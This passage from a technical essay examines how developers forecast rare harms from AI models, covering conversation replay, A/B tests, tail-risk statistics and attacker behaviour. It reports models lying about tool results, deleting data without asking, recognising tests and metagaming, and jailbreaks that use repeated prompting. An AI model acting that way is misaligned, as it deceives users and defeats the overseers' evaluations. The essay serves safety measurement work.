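| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. Lying about tools covers misstating or inventing results from any tool.

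Sampling error could explain why the self-harm forecast missed the live rate. If the forecast came from all 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, it is based on about 11 flagged responses, and the exact 95% confidence interval is 2.7 to 9.8 per 100,000. The same calculation for hate gives 19 to 33 per 100,000, which excludes the live rate of 39.0. For calculator hacking, replay produced about three cases, while the live rate implies about 70.

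The forecasts also tended to be too low, which is the more dangerous error for a launch decision. They were below the live rate in 8 of the 11 categories of disallowed content and sensitive conversations, and above it in only two.

### Was it better than assuming no change?

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 6.7.

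These figures make the forecasts look better than they are, because common harms tend to stay common from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

The preregistered test of this question also found no improvement. It scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the observed count of *K* flagged turns among *N*:

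score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Replay beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (higher). The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two thirds of the time.

This score depends mostly on the common categories, because it penalizes being off by a given factor more heavily when there are more cases. Replay did worse than the old rate on both fabricated facts and self-harm, but the loss on fabricated facts was about 700 times as large. Leaving out fabricated facts would have given replay the better average, while leaving out lying about tools, where it did very well, would have put it much further behind. The test therefore gives little information about replay's value for the rarer harms.

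### Was it better than difficult prompts?

OpenAI's usual tests use real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. To turn their results into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log(live rate) = *α* × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + *β*

Each line was based on only three earlier models, which makes this a fairly weak baseline. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 harmful turns per 100,000. The actual rate in deployment was 11.4, and replay had predicted 12.0.

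Replay gave the better score in 6 of the 9 categories that allow the comparison, with a p-value of 0.047. The p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts and 0.006 with the April ones. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and fixed a programming error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage, which raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues therefore say that this result is not confirmatory. They also corrected a typo in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts that had made replay look better compared with the old rates.

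A developer may care less about the exact rate of a harm than about whether it will become more or less common, and replay did better at predicting this. Across nine categories and three releases, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* leads with these percentages.

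In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. Both did about as well as chance, though many of these changes were small enough to be noise.

Extremism accounts for much of the gap between replay and the difficult prompts in predicting large changes. None of the models failed any difficult prompt about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as a mistake all three times. Replay was right all three times, but each prediction seems to depend on about one extra or missing case in 200,000 turns. Without extremism, replay was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts were right 7 times out of 10.

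Another problem with judging a forecast by the large changes is that nobody knows before the release which rates will change, so the developer needs to know how far to trust replay when it predicts a large change. In 12 of the same 27 cases, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5, and it got the direction right in 10 of them. The predicted sizes were less reliable. For GPT-5.2, replay predicted that self-harm responses would fall by about 80%, but they fell by 9%.

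So replay seems good enough to help a developer decide which categories to investigate, but it can't show that a new model stays within a 20% margin.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because users of the new model send different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release:

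- Replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's conversations should reproduce its live rate. Any gap beyond sampling error comes from the environment.
- Replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations instead changes only the messages, so any further gap comes from the traffic.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will write.

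The two errors can also cancel. If the environment halves the estimated rate and the old traffic doubles it, the forecast will match the actual rate despite both errors. An accurate forecast for one release therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy for the next.

Later releases show some progress. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, and the errors were mostly consistent with noise. The median error was a factor of 1.5 for deception and similar misbehaviour, and several of those errors were too large to be noise.

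OpenAI now also replays the same conversations with both the old and the new model and compares the two simulations. If the simulation halves every rate, the ratio between the models is still correct. This doesn't help if the simulation distorts the rate for only one model, for example because only the new model uses a tool that the simulation handles badly.

This comparison predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If nothing had changed, twenty such tests would still produce two false alarms on average, so either predicted change could be due to chance.

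OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassing responses per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and three months later the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. But the comparison of simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in the measurement.

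Preparing the data can also introduce errors. OpenAI removes identifying information from conversations before replaying them, and it suspects this causes the judge to flag fabricated facts where there are none, possibly more often for one model than for another. The forecasts also exclude the product's other safeguards, which block some bad responses, so OpenAI expects users to see fewer bad responses than it forecast for GPT-5.5.

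### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Even a perfect simulation would have to predict a rate that changes after release. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and found that the rate for a typical category varied more during one model's deployment than it changed when the next model replaced it. The switch between models mattered more only for the categories with the largest changes.

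OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions and other settings during these weeks, though the weights may not have changed, so users aren't the only possible cause of the variation. Some of it is probably chance. If the weekly figures come from the same samples, GPT-5.2 had about 27,000 conversations a week, which would contain only one or two self-harm responses.

Because rates vary this much, the choice of weeks affects both the old model's measured rate and the replay forecast. A long period covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal changes, while recent traffic is more like what the new model will get. The researchers used a long period for their forecasts and later concluded that recent traffic might have been better.

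### Conversations that depend on tools

Replay is hardest when the assistant acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result affects what it does next. The files and websites it used may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk causing the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI has a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees. The imitating model could look up the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. To check realism, the researchers showed a judge a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6%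 of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result depends on how good the judge is. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated continuations by GPT-5.6 Sol passed as real 42% of the time. The models also differed, so the simulation may have become less realistic, or the judge may have detected flaws that the earlier one missed.

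The coding forecasts have had one useful check. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. OpenAI saw increases similar in size to those predicted when its employees began using the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. If each flag were equally likely to come from either model, a split this uneven would occur well under 0.1% of the time. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, but Astra could have behaved better only because it recognised the replay as a test.

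### Do models recognise a replay as a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. Because replay uses real conversations, it should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

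Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model to classify conversations as tests or real use, searched its reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and searched for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, known as metagaming:

| Measure | Live traffic | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
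| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The model identified conventional tests mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Replay is much closer to live traffic on all three measures, but not identical. With about 300,000 conversations in each set, the rates in the second row correspond to roughly 54 cases in live traffic and 21 in replay, a difference too large to be due to chance.

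The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is less reassuring. In the coding replay, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the gap may reflect how often Astra's reasoning refers to tests even in live use. Replaying tasks that Astra itself had handled in live use would separate this tendency from the effect of the replay.

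OpenAI gives two reasons for still trusting the replay. Metagaming was almost equally common in live and simulated traffic, and Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol even without the tasks in which either model showed awareness. But leaving out those tasks only removes awareness that the model put into words. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so some awareness may remain in the other tasks.

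### A version for outside researchers

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat. Its creators collected a million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts missed the live rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

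Outsiders usually can't read the model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found a larger effect in one category, concealed uncertainty, where the error was about three times as large without the reasoning.

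Sheahan and Carroll also tested WildChat forecasts for five models, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a harm that occurs once in 1,000 turns from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to tool use and longer tasks as in the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

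Public conversations are useful mainly because anyone can use them to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge the answers. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios. The two methods ranked the 11 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97).

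This agreement is hard to interpret because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the same underlying quality may produce both results, or that ordinary failures also dominate Petri's scores. They warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so it may share that preference.

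An outsider also can't tell how large the forecast errors are for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll could measure them only because they had OpenAI's live rates. WildChat users were talking to early versions of ChatGPT, so their conversations may be more typical of OpenAI's users than of other companies' users.

### Replay compared with a live A/B test

Replaying past conversations exposes no users to harmful answers, whereas the earlier A/B test to detect a 20% rise in the harm rate could cause 62 additional ones. The developer can therefore run a replay for every candidate model and include kinds of harm that would be indefensible to test on live users.

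However, replay doesn't reduce the number of turns needed. With 200,000 turns per model, the two-arm formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 5 per 100,000 only if the rate nearly triples. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

In a replay, both models can answer the same conversations, which is impossible in an A/B test. This removes chance differences between two groups of users, such as those caused by a heavy user being assigned to one arm. For rare harms, using the same conversations adds little further precision unless both models tend to fail on the same ones.

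The larger difference is that replay has errors that don't shrink with more data. If the environment distorts the ratio between two models' harm rates by 20%, replaying ten million turns will reduce the noise in the estimate but leave it off by 20%. An A/B test of adequate size gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of what the new version changes, provided the judge treats both arms alike.

Replay also leaves out how users react to the new model. The old model wrote all the earlier answers in each replayed conversation, so replay can't show how the new model's own answers would affect later turns. Suppose a new model is slightly more flattering in every response, and after twenty responses the user has come to depend on it. Replay would test each response only as a continuation of the less flattering model's answers, and might find nothing wrong. The forecast for emotional reliance was too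 low by a factor of three, although differences in the environment must explain at least part of that error.

The user's next message can also help a judge find failures. OpenAI found that live conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. A replayed response has no next message, so the judge cannot use this signal.

An A/B test does capture these reactions if it runs long enough. It also captures changes in what existing users ask for once they notice the new model can do more. Replay can only use requests people made to the old model. If the new model can manage a bank account and the old one couldn't, few past conversations will contain a request to move money. Williams and colleagues therefore caution that their results for the GPT-5 series are not evidence that replay will work when a new model can do much more than the last.

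## Where do these methods break down for tail risks?

Williams and colleagues illustrate what a replay can't find with an assistant that fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure, since (1 − 1 ÷ 10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90. By the rule of three, a sample with no failures shows only that the rate is below 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. At a billion conversations a day, the failure would occur about 100 times daily.

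A larger sample lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but a larger service also needs a lower failure rate to have the same number of failures a year. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once a year across all its traffic, a developer needs three years' worth of traffic without a failure, however large the service is. At a billion conversations a day, that is 1.1 trillion conversations.

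### The argument from aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago, because civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone can't establish such rates.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running day and night, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

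Butler and Finelli tested whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

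*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A run of conversations without a failure has an even chance of lasting as long again. After a million such conversations, there is a 50% chance that the first failure will come within the next million, which a service with a billion conversations a day handles in 86 seconds.

A developer's good record adds little assurance about its next release. Under similar assumptions, after *n* successful products the chance that the next one also succeeds is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After eight releases without a catastrophe, the ninth would have a 90% chance of avoiding one. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it treats every release as a draw from the same population.

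Assistants are easier to test than flight computers in that a developer can generate millions of responses in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates when it runs much faster than real use. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that, now that engineers could easily run many simulated tests, the doubt was whether they could trust the simulated environment and the program that decided which outputs were correct.

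For an assistant, the program that detects failures is the judge. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles for a sample in which it finds none. Nobody can directly measure the judge's recall on a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

### How far prior evidence helps

One reply is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can justify, such as 90% confidence that the cars meet a safety target. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

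If *θ* is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most *ε*, then after *n* miles or conversations without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a less strict limit *p* is at least approximately

*θ*e^(−*εn*) ÷ [ *θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*) ]

American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse takes 275 million fatality-free miles. This falls to 69 million if testers start out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if they start out only 10% confident, so including weak prior evidence can make the test longer than leaving it out.

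By the same formula, a million clean conversations can add little confidence. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that catastrophic failures occur at most once in a billion conversations, and wants to show that they occur less than once in 10 million. The million clean conversations raise its confidence from 90% to 90.9%. Reaching 95% takes about 7.5 million clean conversations, or 52 million if the developer starts with 10% confidence.

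Almost all the assurance therefore comes from whatever justified the first 90%. In a car, this could be a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately. The closest equivalent for an AI agent may be a hard limit on what it can spend or delete. A safety filter that is a language model gives much weaker assurance, because it needs the same kind of testing as the assistant.

Staged deployment can limit the risk while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at each stage supports a prediction about the next. If a developer without prior knowledge has seen no failures and increases total traffic by 10%, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 9% chance of a first failure in the added traffic. That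 may be tolerable for an embarrassing failure, but it is far too high for a catastrophic one.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* offers another partial remedy, an upper bound on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid when the developer checks it repeatedly. On recorded coding sessions, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10%. This helps a developer decide when to stop looking for ordinary failures, but 10% is a million times the rate in the opening example.

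### When a few events cause most of the harm

A harm rate counts cases, so it is a good measure of total harm only if cases are of similar severity. Suppose instead that each step up in severity makes a case 20 times as harmful and 10 times as rare:

| Harm per case | Cases per million turns | Total harm per million turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 |
| 8,000 | 0.1 | 800 |

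The most severe cases make up less than 0.1% of cases but cause more than half of the harm. If a new version halves the number of the mildest cases and doubles the number of the most severe, the total number of cases falls by 45% but total harm rises by 50%.

Measuring average harm instead of counting cases doesn't solve the problem. The true average is 1,500 per million turns, but 90% of samples of a million turns contain none of the gravest cases. Those samples give an average of about 700, less than half the true value. A sample with one of the gravest cases gives about 8,700, almost six times the true value. In an A/B test on this metric, the difference between the arms would mostly reflect which one happened to get such a case.

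The table's four-row limit is also arbitrary. A fifth row, with one case in 100 million turns and a harm of 160,000, would more than double the total. If the pattern continued forever, the true average would be infinite, and the sample average would tend to keep rising as the sample grew.

Some real losses seem to follow such a pattern. Statisticians describe it with a tail index *α*: the probability of a loss greater than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−*α*. If *α* is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. In the table, *α* is about 0.77, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyberattacks and similar accidents. When *α* is 0.65, losses that are ten times as rare are about 35 times as large.

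Real losses have a ceiling because the world is finite, but the observed average can still be badly misleading. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that this average tends to be too low because the largest events have not happened yet. For pandemics that killed more than 200,000 people, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) reports a recorded average of 13.9 million deaths, while a curve fitted to the tail gives 20.1 million. For wars, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds that the fitted average can be almost three times the recorded one.

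Fitting a curve requires a record of severe events, which developers of assistants mostly lack. Even a record of failures can mislead if it omits their type. Salako and Muhammad study how to assess a classifier that decides whether a car should intervene, when the logs may not show whether a failure was a needless intervention or a missed danger. They find that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious. An assistant's incident log has a similar gap if it records only "policy violation".

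*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* points out that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if one event can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose 30 million conversations without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 10 million, and one failure could kill a million people. The bound still allows an average of one death per ten conversations, so it is useless as a safety claim. Limiting the damage a single failure can do, for example by restricting an agent's permissions, would help more than a larger sample.

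### Attackers who keep trying

A past failure rate predicts a future one only if people keep asking similar things in similar ways. Attackers search for the assistant's rarest failures, which ordinary users don't usually do. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

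Suppose one turn in a million is an attack, and 1% of attacks succeed. Successful attacts then make up 1 in 100 million turns. Then someone publishes a prompt that works half the time, and ten times as many people try it. The rate rises to 5 per million turns, 500 times what it was, although the model hasn't changed. A narrow confidence interval from the previous month would not include the new rate.

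Rates per turn also don't show how many attackers get what they want. If 1,000 attackers each make 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success, they produce about 1,000 harmful turns. In a billion turns, that is only 1 per million, but about 63% of the attackers succeed at least once, which is all that some of them need.

An attacker can sometimes get a harmful output just by repeating the same prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's output least random. The estimated failure probability was close to zero after a few repetitions and stabilised only after more. If every prompt had a 5.5% chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one failure would be 43% in ten attempts and 94% in fifty. Failure rates differ between prompts,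 so an attacker's actual chances will depend on the prompt.

Tests with few repetitions can hide differences between models. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in their expected number of failures at deployment scale.

Many dangerous tasks take several steps, and the risk then depends heavily on whether a failed attempt destroys earlier progress. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, model a task as *k* milestones, each passed with a small probability *p* per attempt. With *B* attempts in total, the chance of completing the task is approximately

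- *Bp*^*k* if every failure sends the attacker back to the start;
- (*Bp*)^*k* ÷ *k*! if the attacker keeps every milestone, provided *Bp* is small.

If an attacker must pass four milestones and each attempt has a 1% chance of passing the next one, the chance of passing all four within 100 attempts is about 1 in a million when a failure erases earlier progress and 1.8% when it doesn't. An attacker who splits a project across separate conversations keeps the progress made in each one.

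The same record can therefore support very different claims. Suppose an evaluator tests an AI agent ten times at each of four milestones, and the agent fails every time. If each failure erases the agent's progress, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

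Both figures assume that the chance of success in real use never exceeds the chance in the test, regardless of what happened earlier. An attacker who learns from refusals breaks this assumption, and so does one who starts with a jailbreak that works at every milestone. If 1% of attackers have such a jailbreak and nobody else ever succeeds, each milestone has a 1% success rate, yet 1% of attackers complete all four.

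A developer can get closer to the real risk by giving skilled testers a fixed amount of time and number of attempts, then reporting what share of them succeed. OpenAI considers this kind of adversarial testing a necessary complement to replay. The result applies only to the skills and methods of those testers. It also doesn't give the rate of harmful outputs in live traffic, because nobody knows how many attackers there will be.

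### When one arm affects the other

A/B tests assume that each user's outcome depends only on the version that user gets. If users in different arms affect each other (interference), the measured difference can be too small or too large.

Suppose a new version invents more convincing medical claims, and people pass them on. Some of their friends then ask the old version about the claims, and it agrees with them. If everyone had the new version, its own errors would add 4 harmful turns per 100,000 and the spread of false claims would add 6. With half of the users on each version, the spread adds about 3 to each arm, so the test measures a difference of 4, although a full launch would add 10.

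Attackers can cause the opposite error. An attacker whose account lands in the better-protected arm can open another account. Suppose attackers cause 10 harmful turns per 100,000 in each of two equal arms, then discover that the new version is slightly easier to fool and all move there. The rate falls to 0 in the old version's arm and rises to a little over 20 in the new one's. The developer might conclude that the new version adds about 20 harmful turns per 100,000, but launching it to everyone would leave the overall rate only slightly above 10.

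Assigning whole schools, companies or regions to one version keeps more of the contact between users within an arm, but users in the same group tend to resemble each other. With 1,000 users per group and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the design effect is about 11, meaning the test needs about 11 times as many users as one that assigns them individually. For a rare harm, that can be more users than the service has. Grouping also doesn't help when a false claim spreads to the public.

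AI agents also link the arms of an experiment, because an agent running the new version may send instructions to one running the old version. A judge that reads each record separately may find nothing wrong in either. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* leaves groups of interacting agents to future work, because a valid bound would have to account for how the agents depend on one another.

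### Harm that a response or a short test doesn't show

If dependence on an assistant takes months to develop, a two-week A/B test will miss it even if the judge reads every conversation. The developer could keep a random group of users on the old version for half a year and ask both them and users of the new version about their lives outside the product. But by then the developer will probably have released several newer versions, so the result will come too late to inform the original launch.

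Serious harm can also look like an improvement in server logs, because someone who ends up in hospital stops sending messages and their later turns drop out of the harm rate. The logs also omit people who never use the assistant. If it helps a stalker write messages, the victim's distress appears in neither arm of the experiment, so the harm is counted only if a judge recognises the purpose of the text.

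Other outputs do damage long after the conversation. Suppose an assistant writes code with security holes, and half of the holes that criminals eventually exploit are exploited within six months. At the end of a four-week test with steady traffic, only about 5% of the eventual attacks will have happened. Waiting for actual damage would thus take roughly 20 times as much traffic as judging the code immediately, provided the judge can find the holes.

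Using another model as the judge helps less than its average accuracy suggests. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar problem with backup software. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 10,000 turns, and the judge misses 1 in 1,000 such mistakes in a general test. If these failures were independent, 1 in 10 million turns would contain an unnoticed mistake. If the judge instead misses half of the mistakes the assistant actually makes, the figure is 1 in 20,000.

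Reports from outside the service, such as from hospitals, police or security researchers, can reveal harms that the judge missed. They rarely provide a rate, because nobody knows what share of cases gets reported. But a single confirmed case can show that a category of harm exists, and the judge can then check for it.

### Missing traffic and new abilities

Even a perfect judge can't estimate harm in traffic that it never sees, such as the temporary chats missing from OpenAI's replays. If a share *m* of traffic is missing, the overall rate is

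(1 − *m*) × (rate in observed traffic) + *m* × (rate in missing traffic)

The data contain no information about harms in unobserved traffic. This may matter little for a common harm, but for a rare one, a small amount of missing traffic can account for more harm than all the observed traffic. Suppose a developer has shown that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million observed turns, but 1% of traffic is missing. If the harm rate in that traffic is 1 in 10,000, it alone adds 1 per million to the overall rate, ten times the bound. This is plausible because people who plan to misuse an assistant have good reason to choose the products with the least monitoring.

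Weighting can correct for traffic that is underrepresented, but not for traffic that is missing. For example, a developer can adjust the bound on undiscovered failures if they know how much more common each task is in real use than in the test. A new failure on a task that is ten times as common in real use counts ten times, and the developer may then need up to ten times as many clean sessions. For products that are missing altogether, a developer could run an automatic judge inside them and collect only totals, where contracts and privacy rules allow it.

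A change of model or setting weakens the evidence in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with 69 million fatality-free miles that gets a software update or moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no less safe after the change, it needs no more fatality-free miles. With 99% confidence it needs another 19 million, and with 80% confidence another 170 million. That is more than the 69 million needed to start again with the original 90% confidence in the safety target. An assessor who is only fairly sure that a new model is no worse than the old one can't rely much on the old model's record.

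In conventional engineering, designers limit this problem by changing one part at a time and testing it thoroughly, but retraining a language model can change its behaviour everywhere at once. A developer can still release new tools separately, with narrow permissions at first, to gather some evidence about each one before many people depend on it.

Harms from new abilities are even harder to estimate, because an old model may have been harmless only through incompetence. Suppose 1 in 10,000 turns asks for a working cyberattack, and the old model agrees to 1 in 1,000 of these requests but its code never works. The measured rate of successful attacks is zero. If a new model refuses just as often but writes code that works, the rate becomes 1 in 10 million turns, or 100 a day for a service with a billion turns daily. Williams and colleagues warn that even oversampling risky conversations won't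 be enough if old conversations don't elicit the new model's abilities. Measuring refusals separately from skill would have revealed the weakness earlier, since the old model already agreed to 100 such requests a day.

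## Can rates be estimated below what traffic samples can show?

A harm rate of 1 in 10 million turns can arise in two ways. Every prompt (the user's message plus the conversation so far) may have a 1-in-10-million chance of getting a harmful response, because language models generate text partly at random. Or one prompt in 10 million may get a harmful response every time. Counting harmful turns doesn't show which is the case, and it requires the same enormous sample either way.

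Rare outputs are easier to study than rare prompts. A developer can have the model answer one prompt thousands of times and compute the exact probability that the model assigns to any response. Importance sampling draws responses from a substitute model that fails more often, then uses these probabilities to correct for the difference. Extrapolation measures failure where it is common and extends the trend to where it is rare.

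Wu and Hilton (2025) posed the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, for outputs that only rare prompts produce. They fed random text to three small models and asked how often a given token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice for what comes next. The models always picked their top choice, so only the prompts were random. The true rates lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and establishing them took about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of text. With a budget of only 65,536 model runs, oversampling the prompts most likely to produce the token gave the best estimates. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity did worse, but still better than direct sampling. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no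 prompts that produce the token, which makes the estimate zero.

### Drawing from a model that fails more often

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model responds harmfully to one particular prompt. It draws *n* responses from a substitute, such as a version of the model with weaker safety training, and a judge labels them. The estimated probability of failure is

(1 ÷ *n*) × Σ *Yᵢ* × *p*(*yᵢ*) ÷ *q*(*yᵢ*)

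where *Yᵢ* is 1 if response *yᵢ* is harmful and 0 if not, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the real model and the substitute would write exactly that response. The weights do the same job as in risk-weighted sampling of traffic. The estimate is unbiased as long as the substitute can produce every harmful response that the real model can.

In this invented example, the real model fails in two ways, with a total probability of 10 in 100,000:

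| Way of failing | Real model | Substitute A | Weight with A | Substitute B | Weight with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% | 0.00004 |
| Second | 8 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.0002 | 0.001% | 8 |

Of 100 responses from substitute A, about 50 are harmful. The estimate is then 50 × 0.0002 ÷ 100, or 10 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 10%. Direct sampling would need a million responses for the same precision.

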